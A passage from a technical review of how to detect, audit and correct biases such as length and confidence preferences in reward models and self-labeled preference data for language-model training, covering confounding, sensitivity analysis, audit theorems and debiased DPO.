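Computer vision researchers met the same problem earlier. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied networks that recognize objects or activities in photographs of people. In the original data, some labels appeared more often with men and others with women. The researchers discarded images until each label appeared about equally often with both.

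To measure the remaining bias, they trained a second network to guess a person's gender from the first network's predictions. They compared its accuracy with what it could achieve from the true labels, with enough random errors added to make them as inaccurate as the predictions. The difference is the amount of gender information the first network added.

| Dataset | Gender guessed from true labels: original → balanced | Gender guessed from predictions: original → balanced | Added by the network: original → balanced |
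|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects) | 67.7% → 53.2% | 70.5% → 63.2% | 9.9 → 10.4 points |
| imSitu (activities) | 68.3% → 54.0% | 76.9% → 74.8% | 20.5 → 21.6 points |

Balancing removed nearly all the gender information from the labels but didn't reduce the amount that the networks added. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabeled features in the datasets. For example, children may appear in many cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men. A network that associates children with cooking will then predict cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training images.

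They didn't test this explanation separately, and their measure may overstate the bias. The second network received numerical scores from the first but only yes-or-no values for the true labels, and detailed scores can carry more information. But this affects the original and balanced datasets alike, so it doesn't explain why balancing didn't help.

In preference data, a feature that correlates with length, such as the number of paragraphs or examples, could play the same role as children in cooking scenes. A reward model trained on length-balanced pairs could learn to favor that feature and so still prefer longer answers.

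Wang and colleagues had more success training the network to remove from its internal representation the cues a competing network could use to predict gender. On the original COCO data, this cut the added information from 9.9 to 4.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. The method can remove unlabeled stand-ins for gender because it targets anything that reveals it. It wouldn't remove an unmeasured feature unrelated to the measured one.

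In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens to such an unrelated feature. They made images of urban cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks, each with a background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, and the two cues were independent of each other for a given type. They then applied standard corrections that used labels for the background, the object or both.

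| Correction | Accuracy lost with an unusual background | Accuracy lost with an unusual object | Accuracy lost with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Reweighting by background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Subsampling by background | None | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Reweighting by object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling by object | 60.2 | None | 62.4 |
| Reweighting by both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
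| Subsampling by both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Correcting for one cue increased the accuracy loss from the other by a factor of up to 3.9. Some of the increase under subsampling may come from the smaller dataset, since balancing a 95% cue leaves only about a tenth of the images. But reweighting keeps all the images and still at least doubled the loss from the uncorrected cue. Correcting for both cues reduced both losses, though subsampling also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 97.6% to 71.1%.

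The last column is more encouraging, because every correction reduced the loss when both cues were misleading. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this pattern with a simple linear model in which a classifier adds up evidence from the true signal and several shortcuts. Removing one shortcut leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. Some examples still get worse because the removed shortcut happened to point to the right answer and was offsetting another shortcut.

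Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for better content, 1.5 for greater length and 2 for a confident tone. If the better of two answers is longer but hedged, it wins by $1 + 1.5 - 2 = 0.5$ points. Without the length bonus, it loses by 1 point. If the better answer is shorter and hedged, it loses by 2.5 points with the length bonus and by 1 point without it.

Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never reduces accuracy in the worst group of examples, although it can reduce accuracy in other groups. The proof also shows that a developer doesn't have to find every shortcut, because predictions are correct in all groups once the true signal outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

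The result holds if the shortcuts are independent of one another for a given label and every training example has been edited to remove the shortcut. In Alavi's simulations with fully edited data, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. When only half the examples were edited, the shortcut kept some of its weight and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

Hidden features also leave less room for mistakes in the edits themselves. This matters for methods that rewrite responses, because a rewrite meant to change only the length may damage the content. If a share $\delta$ of the edits does this while the label stays the same, all groups still come out right as long as

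$$\delta < \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

where $p$ is how often the true signal agrees with the label and $R$ is the sum of the log-odds that each remaining shortcut agrees with it. If the true signal agrees 95% of the time and there is one remaining shortcut that agrees 80% of the time, the method can tolerate errors in up to 17% of the edits. With two such shortcuts, the limit falls to 1%.

### Hidden aims behind the trusted labels

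Unmeasured features can also distort the trusted dataset, and some of them belong to the annotators rather than the responses. In many preference datasets, people write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain that the annotator's aim or expertise is then a confounder because it influences both the prompt and the choice. In their example, medical experts ask more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more detailed answers.

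This can mislead a developer who matches rates by prompt type. Suppose that experts choose the longer answer 80% of the time and other users 40% of the time, whatever the prompt. If experts write 90% of the technical prompts and 10% of the rest, the longer answer wins 76% of technical comparisons and 44% of the others. These rates differ only because experts write more of the technical prompts. If other users later write half of the technical prompts, the correct rate for those prompts falls to 60%, and a model matched to 76% will be too wordy.

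Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a stronger version of this problem with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators who judged helpfulness mostly wrote ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. They used an extended version, to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels for the missing combinations of aim and prompt type. They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which were given the annotator's aim. When aim and prompt type always went together in training, every model scored below 55% on the combinations absent from training. Mixing the combinations in training improved all three.

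The failure comes from a lack of latent overlap, which is the overlap condition applied to underlying features instead of whole texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also measured a milder lack of latent overlap using UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labeled pairs with a fixed formula that weighted truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%, then varied the correlation between the two in the training data.

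| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The negative correlation in the test pairs caused some of the drop, since accuracy fell by 4.8 points even when the two features were uncorrelated in training. But the drop was about twice as large, at 9.8 points, when the training correlation was 0.9, and the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. A reward model that hasn't learned which of two features people value may judge ordinary pairs well but fail on pairs where the features don't vary together as they usually do. A length correction can produce such pairs by training a model to write answers that are, for example, unusually short for how confident they sound.

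Leaving out a relevant feature also biases the estimate for any measured feature correlated with it. If people value completeness and complete answers tend to be longer, a trusted length rate counts a preference for completeness as a preference for length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking annotators for their reasons, recording more about who they are, and deliberately varying the features of the responses they compare. They describe confounding by unrecorded aims as an open problem.

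### How strong would a hidden feature have to be?

Statisticians can't rule out hidden causes in observational data, but they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong such a cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. As *Sensitivity analysis under the $f$-sensitivity models* (2022) explains, this method gives the range of effects possible under an assumed maximum strength of hidden confounding, rather than a single estimate.

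The idea goes back to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues on smoking. Some skeptics had suggested that a genetic trait caused people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. The paper showed that if smokers had nine times the cancer risk of nonsmokers, a trait that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and no known trait came close to that ratio.

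Conclusions about smaller effects can be much more fragile. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) examines how a heart procedure relates to patients' deaths. A hidden factor would erase the estimated effect if it explained about 4.2% of the remaining variation in both who had the procedure and who died.

The example at the start of this section allows the same kind of calculation. Suppose that the labeler's weight on the hidden feature is $h$ instead of 1. Closing the length gap then improves the labels only if

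$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+h^2}} > \frac{1.39}{\sqrt{2.69+h^2}}, \quad \text{that is, if } h < 0.90$$

With a weight of 1, the hidden feature $h$ was just strong enough to make the correction harmful. Matching the trusted gap is more robust and improves the labels up to a weight of about 1.4. A developer can't measure $h$ but can compare these thresholds with the labeler's weights on known features. If none of those weights is close to 0.90, an unknown feature that strong would be surprising.

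Paul Rosenbaum's method for matched pairs also suits preference data, because each pair has one winner and one longer response. The method assumes that a hidden feature can shift the odds within a pair by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. If length had no effect of its own, a hidden feature correlated with length could make the longer response win with probability at most $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the labeler chose the longer response 80% of the time. A hidden feature could explain this without any preference for length only if $\Gamma$ were at least 4. A $\Gamma$ of 1.5 would be enough to explain the trusted rate of 60%. The annotators' mild preference for longer answers could therefore easily come from another feature, such as completeness, but the labeler's strong preference is harder to explain this way.

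The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, summarizes the required strength in one number. For an effect with a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

A hidden feature would need a risk ratio of at least $E$ with both the supposed cause and the outcome to explain the effect completely. Calculating $E$ is easy, but judging whether such a feature is plausible requires knowledge of the subject. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) has language models make that judgment for medical studies and suggest three possible hidden factors for each study. A developer could use similar prompts to list features that a labeler might favor.

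There seems to be no published sensitivity analysis of preference training data. The closest work is *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), in which Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The order of the rivers in the question biased the models' answers, and the models also favored the more famous river and the one whose name was more closely associated with words like "longest". They balanced these three cues and the models' own knowledge so that every combination occurred equally often. They note that this protects only against the cues they measured, so an unmeasured one could still bias the results.

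The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more famous item was also the larger one. By the formula, those ratios give E-values of 1.4 to 1.8, so a fairly modest hidden cue could account for the whole apparent effect of fame. The order of the two items had a much larger effect, with a ratio of almost 2 for one small model. Hidden properties of the items can't explain that effect, because Lehmann and colleagues asked every question in both orders. Rewriting a response to change its length would give a developer similar protection, provided the rewrite changed nothing else.

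Self-labeling over several rounds makes the conclusions less secure. Studies of sequential decisions, such as a series of medical treatments, use a related version of $\Gamma$. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), $\Gamma$ limits how much the odds of a decision can change once the hidden factor is known. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparisons of treatment policies in two medical applications held up at values of $\Gamma$ above 5 if a hidden factor could affect only one decision. If it could affect every decision, the comparisons stopped being informative near 1.5. A labeler's hidden preference can likewise affect every round of training, so a correction that looks safe for one round may not be safe for three.

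## Can an audit tell a removed bias from a hidden one?

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured feature would have to be to change a result, but it can't show whether a correction has pushed the trained model toward such a feature. Rechecking the matched statistic can't show this either. If a developer adjusts the self-labeled pairs until their length gap equals the trusted dataset's, the two gaps will match whether the bias has disappeared or moved to another feature.

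Lamparth and colleagues prove a version of this for corrections that subtract a feature from the score. Suppose we regress the labeler's scores on length, confidence and flattery, then correct each score by subtracting the length slope times the length. The same regression on the corrected scores gives a length slope of exactly zero and leaves the other two slopes unchanged. This follows from algebra, so it holds whether the correction is good or bad. Repeating the regression on new responses from the same source tests only for sampling error.

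A length-controlled win rate is a better check because it uses the trained model's own answers. But it adjusts only for length, the feature the developer corrected. A model that now gives overconfident answers instead of long ones could even get a higher rate than before if the judge also favors confidence.

### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two models trained from the same starting point, one on the original scores and one on the corrected ones. The classification depends on how the correction changes the answers' average true quality and their average level of every other nuisance feature.

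| True quality | Other nuisance features unchanged | Another nuisance feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The length penalty that made a small Llama model less accurate and more confident is an example of harmful substitution. The failures of the length-balanced reward models in *A Long Way to Go* and in Bu and colleagues' experiments are harder to classify. They look like overcorrection, but neither experiment tracked a second feature, so they could also be harmful substitution.

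The outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the labeler's scores rise with length among average-length responses but fall with length among much shorter ones. A correction estimated on average-length responses subtracts 1.0 point for each standard deviation of length, which leads to harmful substitution. A correction estimated on responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter adds 1.4 points. This raises true quality, because longer responses are slightly better in the simulation, but it also changes another nuisance feature. A developer therefore needs to know whether the trusted responses are about as long as the model's own.

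### Why scores on a fixed set of responses can't separate the outcomes

Most audits of a correction use an audit distribution, a fixed set of responses such as a reward-model benchmark. After training, however, the model writes different responses, the policy-induced distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can always distinguish success from side effects, substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set.

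The proof uses four cases that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes. Suppose the labeler's score is the sum of length, confidence and true quality. In the audit set, these three are independent, each with variance 1. The correction subtracts length from the score.

The cases differ only in the starting model, whose responses may combine the three features differently than the audit set does. As in the earlier model of reinforcement learning, removing length from the score changes the average of any other feature by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length in the starting model's responses. The results below use $\beta = 1$.

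| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the scores and the correction are the same in every row, so any audit gives the same result for every row. The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, which would make confidence fall in the middle two rows. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as substitution, but a fall in a feature that the labeler overvalues is hardly a new bias. The table therefore uses a negative correlation, which makes confidence rise, and the proof works equally well.

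The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues support the claim that audits sometimes mislead by citing a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest language model.

The proof also assumes that the audit responses don't come from the starting model. If they do, an auditor who knows $\beta$ can weight each response by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$ to estimate what the trained model will write. This exception matters for self-labeled data, where the model writes its own responses. But the estimate becomes unreliable if training favors responses that the starting model rarely writes, and the auditor still has to measure quality and the other features. The starting model also changes every round, so a correction that succeeds in the first round may fail in the second.

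An audit that only checks how a reward model ranks responses can also miss a change in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on reinforcement learning as halving $\beta$, so the trained model moves further from its starting point. Subtracting a feature usually changes the scale too. Self-labeling largely avoids this problem because it uses the scores only to choose and rank pairs.

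### Measuring the trained models' answers

A second theorem shows that an auditor can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every other nuisance feature in the answers of both trained models. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to collect. It also applies to DPO, whether the correction changes the scores, the pairs or the loss, because the auditor needs only the two trained models.

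The audit is reliable only if its list of features is complete. If the auditor measures length, confidence and sycophancy but the model has learned to invent supporting details, the correction can look fully successful. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say that passing the audit rules out substitution only among the measured features.

Their definition of a nuisance feature is also narrow, covering only features that have no relation to true quality once the other listed features are held fixed. Length is often related to quality even then, so an audit of a correction for flattery might not count a shift toward longer answers as substitution.

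The comparison also uses only averages. If a correction makes a model more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones by the same amount, average confidence doesn't change, even though users would be worse off.

With a finite sample, the auditor also needs a margin of error for each feature. Testing more features catches more side effects but raises more false alarms. If 20 independent features are all unchanged and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a missed substitution worse than a false alarm.

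### A re-test of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections on five reward models. One was the fitted length curve from Huang and colleagues. The other was the method from *One Bias After Another*, which some of the same researchers had developed and which removes a direction from the model's activations. Lamparth and colleagues used each corrected reward model to choose the best of several sampled answers instead of training a model, which would take more compute.

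By the usual measure, which pools the answers to all prompts, the fitted curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models now favored shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favored longer answers to the same problem after the correction, and the four newer ones did so more strongly than before.

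A pooled curve also picks up differences between prompts. Suppose a reward model's score rises by 0.004 points per word among answers to the same prompt, but by 0.010 points per word across all prompts. Subtracting 0.010 points per word removes the overall trend but leaves a penalty of 0.006 points per word within each prompt. Preference pairs always contain two answers to the same prompt, so this penalty is what affects the labels.

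A better statistic is the slope estimated after subtracting each prompt's average score and average length. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes neither this statistic nor training.

The effect on answer quality was mixed. The length-controlled win rate fell below its uncorrected level in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points in one case. Two of these declines were larger than the margin of error. The activation method did better, improving results for four of the five reward models. The failures may have been either overcorrection or harmful substitution, since the re-test didn't track other features.

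Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to establish a clean success.

| Evidence on true quality | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting, either in the original work or in the re-test | 5 |
| Quality rose in the optimized model's answers, but the work didn't report the other features needed | 12 |
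| No measurement of quality in the optimized model's answers | 13 |

The survey doesn't show that these corrections failed, and many of the 12 may well be clean successes. But none of the 30 works measured confidence in the optimized model's answers, the feature that rose in Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment with a length penalty.

### Finding features to add to the list

An audit can miss biases that involve features not on its list, and researchers have built several tools for extending that list. Movva and colleagues' sparse autoencoder, described earlier, can find candidate features in preference pairs, but a feature's correlation with the labels doesn't show that the labeler used it.

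*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for features inside a reward model instead. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. The researchers then classify the feature as positive or negative by how it correlates with human preferences. One positive feature responds to structured, analytical content such as calculations and code. Such content often helps, but a reward model could also overvalue its appearance, so a positive correlation doesn't rule out a bias.

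Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) test features more directly in *SteerRM*, but their method requires someone to name the bias first. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text, and looked for internal features that were consistently more active for the formatted version. Turning off the top ten raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test of whether style misleads reward models, by an average of 7.3 points across six models, which shows that the features affected the scores. Most of the strongest candidates were in the model's second to fourth layers, which process surface patterns, so the method may work less well for a bias like flattery.

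In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns to test, so no one has to name a feature in advance. Each pattern is written as a short program that returns yes or no for any text. The procedure then tests whether each pattern predicts the label in one part of the data and again in another, correcting for the number of tests.

An auditor can check whether a trained classifier relies on a surviving pattern by having a language model edit the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier becomes less likely to predict the label associated with the pattern, the pattern counts as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of ten patterns that predicted the labels, the BERT model relied on nine and the RoBERTa model on six.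 One pattern that multiplied the odds of a label by about ten had no confirmed effect on either model. A strong pattern in self-labeled pairs may therefore have little effect on the model trained on them.

They also ran the first two steps on the preference pairs in RewardBench 2, though without a reward model to check for reliance. The patterns included length, list items and Markdown headers. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, but refusing a harmful request may be the right answer, so finding a pattern doesn't show that it is a bias. The method also misses features that a simple yes-or-no rule can't capture, such as a subtle tone. In one subset, none of the 95 proposed patterns survived, which could mean either that the labels contained no surface bias or that the patterns couldn't express it.

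*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes features in ordinary language, which allows for a wider range of features. Its explainer model reads two responses that a reward model has scored and suggests what made one score higher, such as a concrete example. A language model then adds this feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. *RewardExplainer* uses the explanations that pass to train the explainer further with DPO.

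For a reward model called FsfairX, this training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48% with the best explainer. GPT-4o's explanations passed 36% of the time. Across three reward models and three explainers, the final rates ranged from 38% to 48%, so most explanations still failed. Some of those that passed probably did so by luck. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about a quarter of useless explanations would pass both tests. A developer should therefore repeat the edits on many pairs before adding a feature to the audit.

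The same test can work for a self-labeling model, with its implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. The test identifies which features the labeler rewards, but people still have to decide which of them it rewards too much.

### Choosing a correction for each dataset

BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, deals with the narrower problem of a developer who has a list of possible biases but doesn't know which ones matter in a new dataset. The method trains a network similar to a sparse autoencoder so that a separate internal number tracks each listed feature, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. It uses both natural differences between responses and rewrites that add or remove the feature.

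A reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal activations. For feature $a$, BiasReducer estimates the direction $C_a$ in which the activations vary with the feature and reduces the part of the weights $w$ that points that way:

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a + \epsilon}\,C_a$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The strength $\lambda$ is the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. This limit partly protects against overcorrection, but only on responses like those in the held-out pairs.

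For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the original scores vary with them and, separately, by how much each correction would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies either the top correction or several at once. This step needs no preference labels, so a developer could use it on self-labeled responses to decide which features to examine first.

Liu and colleagues tested it on five reward models and three benchmarks designed to expose biases.

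| Correction | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | +6.2 points | +15.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Several features | +8.3 points | +18.0 points | +6.9 points |

The gains are large, but they come from fixed sets of responses, so the first theorem applies to them. A benchmark in which style often favors the wrong answer may also give a high score to a model that has learned to penalize style. Before the correction, one of the reward models was right on only 20.3% of pairs in Arena-StyleConflict, far below chance, which suggests that reversing its preferences would have looked like a large improvement.

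The tests on optimized answers are therefore more informative. Liu and colleagues used an original and a corrected Mistral reward model to select answers and to train two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Claude Sonnet 5 then graded the answers for quality, unnecessary length and sycophancy. The corrected reward model reduced both biases while quality stayed about the same. This comes closer to the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for, but Claude didn't grade confidence and may have biases of its own.

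### An audit for self-labeled pairs

A developer can adapt Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations into an audit for self-labeled data. Before making any correction, the developer divides the features into those to match and those to hold out. For example, the correction might match length and bullet points, while the audit tracks hedging, stated confidence, flattery and any features the discovery tools have confirmed. The held-out features must not influence the choice of penalty or weights, because a feature that the correction has been tuned to improve is no longer an independent test.

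The first check requires no training. If the labeler chooses the best of 16 responses, its choices show what mild optimization of its score would favor. The developer can compare the held-out features in those responses with and without the correction. A sharp fall in hedging, for instance, would be a reason to revise the correction before training. Passing this check isn't enough, because a bias that doesn't show up in the training pairs can still appear in the trained model's answers, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiments.

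The next step is to train one model with the correction and one without, keeping the prompts and number of steps the same. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. In self-labeling, each starting model writes and labels its own pairs, so each needs its own penalty or weights. With two starting models and three random seeds, the comparison takes 12 training runs, which may be practical for a method with short training rounds, such as DICE.

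Each trained model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and the next round's labeler scores them. The developer subtracts each prompt's averages and estimates how the score varies with each matched and held-out feature, separately for each type of prompt so that opposite preferences don't cancel out.

The remaining evidence comes from trusted annotators, who compare the corrected and uncorrected models' answers to the same prompts without knowing which model wrote which. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The annotators and the labeler also judge the same pairs of answers from the corrected model, so any difference between their preferences can't come from differences in the responses.

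Suppose the annotators prefer the corrected model's answers 54% of the time, but the share of answers with hedges has fallen from 12% to 7%. When only one answer in a pair is hedged, the annotators choose the unhedged one 50% of the time and the labeler chooses it 64% of the time. The correction has improved the answers, but it has also reduced hedging, a side effect that the labeler is likely to strengthen in the next round. Matching the length gap again wouldn't reveal this.

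Annotators can share the labeler's biases, so some prompts should have checkable answers, such as trivia or mathematics questions. If accuracy on these prompts falls after the correction, the developer can try the correction at half strength. An improvement over no correction would suggest that the original penalty was too large. If no partial correction helps, length was probably a useful signal for that model, and the developer should not correct for it. The developer has to repeat the audit in every round, because each round begins with a different model.

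## Can trusted labels correct the bias without naming the feature?

Developers can use trusted labels to make a correction as well as to check one. If trusted annotators label a sample of pairs that the labeler has also labeled, a developer can estimate the labeler's average error from the disagreements and subtract it, without knowing whether length, tone or something else caused it. Matching can't do this because it corrects only listed features. But subtracting the average error depends on having trusted labels for the right responses, and it has worked less well when a model labels its own data.

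### Correcting an average

The basic idea comes from survey sampling. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to predictions from any machine-learning model. Suppose a model has predicted the answer $f$ for $N$ cases, and there are also $n$ cases with both a prediction and a trusted answer $z$. The corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (f_j - z_j)$$

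The first term is the average prediction, and the second is the average error on the cases with trusted answers. The result is unbiased no matter how poor the predictions are, as long as both sets of cases come from the same source and the model hasn't trained on the trusted answers.

Suppose a labeler picks the longer response in 80% of 1,000 pairs. Annotators then label 100 more pairs from the same source. They pick the longer response in 60 of these pairs, while the labeler picks it in 80. The labeler's average error is therefore 20 points, and subtracting it from the original 80% gives a corrected rate of 60%. If the labeler and annotators disagree on only 20 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 8.2 points, compared with 9.6 points for the 100 trusted labels alone.

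That gain is small, and it can become a loss. If the labeler wrongly picks the longer response 25 times and the shorter one five times, the average error is still 20 points, but the margin grows to 10.3 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by weighting the predictions according to their quality. Even so, *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can do worse than a small set of trusted labels alone. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between predictions and trusted answers is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.10 with 100 trusted labels and 0.35 with ten.

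There is also a limit on how many trusted labels a model's judgments can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. They found even smaller savings in their experiments. The proof concerns evaluation rather than training, but a model that judges its own answers is likely to face a similar limit.

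### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to DPO's loss instead of an average. Their method, debiased DPO, has four steps:

1. The labeler labels a large set of $N$ pairs, and the developer computes the ordinary DPO loss on them.
2. The labeler also labels the $n$ pairs that already have trusted labels.
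3. For each of those pairs, the developer computes the loss with the labeler's label and subtracts the loss with the trusted label.
4. The developer subtracts the weighted average of these differences from the loss in the first step and trains the model on the result.

If $\hat z$ is the labeler's label, $z$ the trusted one and $\ell$ the DPO loss on one pair, the corrected loss is

$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi, \hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\pi, \hat z_j) - \ell_j(\pi, z_j)\big]$$

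The weight $w_j$ is needed because the responses in the trusted pairs may not come from the model that wrote the self-labeled pairs. It is a density ratio, the probability that the model would write the two responses divided by the probability that the trusted dataset's writers would. If the model is twice as likely as those writers to write each response, the weight is 4.

With the right weights, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss from having the annotators label every pair. If the labeler picks the longer response 80% of the time and the annotators would do so 60% of the time, the model learns from a rate of 60%. The same holds for a confident tone or any other feature, measured or not. Just adding trusted pairs to the training data, as DICE does, corrects much less of the bias. If a fifth of the pairs in this example have trusted labels, the model still learns from a rate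 of 76%.

Pairs on which the labeler and annotators agree contribute nothing to the correction. On the others, the bracket is the implicit reward of the annotators' choice minus that of the labeler's choice, so training widens this lead. In ordinary DPO, the gradient with respect to the lead shrinks as the lead grows, but here it stays constant. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately could therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the lead on a few disputed pairs, without learning anything general. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards, and in the experiments Xia and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data.

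### What the error depends on

Xia and colleagues bound the difference in true reward between the trained model and the best one that DPO could find with trusted labels on everything. Up to a constant, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\left(\frac{v}{N}\right)^{1/4} + \left(\frac{v\,\nu}{n}\right)^{1/4} + \nu^{1/2}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right]$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the model and $\nu$ is the rate at which the labeler and annotators disagree.

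The first term shrinks as the labeler labels more pairs. The second shrinks with more trusted labels or less disagreement, so halving the disagreement rate helps as much as doubling the trusted labels. Halving either term takes 16 times as many pairs, or four times as many under stricter assumptions. The third term is the error in the estimated weights, which matters less when disagreement is rare and disappears when the weights are known. With enough labels and the right weights, no term for the labeler's bias remains.

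The factor in front grows when $\beta$ is small, because the model then responds more strongly to errors in the reward. It also contains $\epsilon$, a lower limit on the probability of any response under the reference model. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The bound therefore shows what the error depends on but gives no useful estimate of its size.

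### Tests with three kinds of bias

Xia and colleagues tested the method on movie reviews with positive sentiment, summaries of Reddit posts, and single-turn dialogue. They gave each labeler a bias tied to a specific feature. The sentiment labeler favored the first response when the two scores were close. The summary labeler, Qwen3-1.7B, always picked the longer summary if the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. The dialogue labeler favored responses that it was likely to write itself. The labelers agreed with the trusted labels only 63–67% of the time.

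A fifth of the pairs had trusted labels. Ordinary DPO trained on all the pairs as if every label were equally good, while the oracle had trusted labels for all of them.

| Task | Labeler's bias | Ordinary DPO | Debiased DPO | Oracle DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Own likelihood | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

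The figures are win rates, measured against the model before DPO for sentiment and against responses from the dataset for the other tasks. Debiased DPO used no information about which feature caused the bias, and it closed 55% of the gap to the oracle for sentiment, 29% for summaries and 35% for dialogue. The improvement on dialogue is about the size of the margin of error, and each result comes from a single trained model.

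A sentiment model supplied the trusted labels for the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the summaries and dialogue, so none came directly from people. The same models also judged the results, so the table shows how well training reproduced their preferences. With GPT-6 Luna as an independent judge, the gains were smaller, at 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue. Xia and colleagues don't report the lengths of the trained model's summaries, so it isn't clear how much of the length bias remained.

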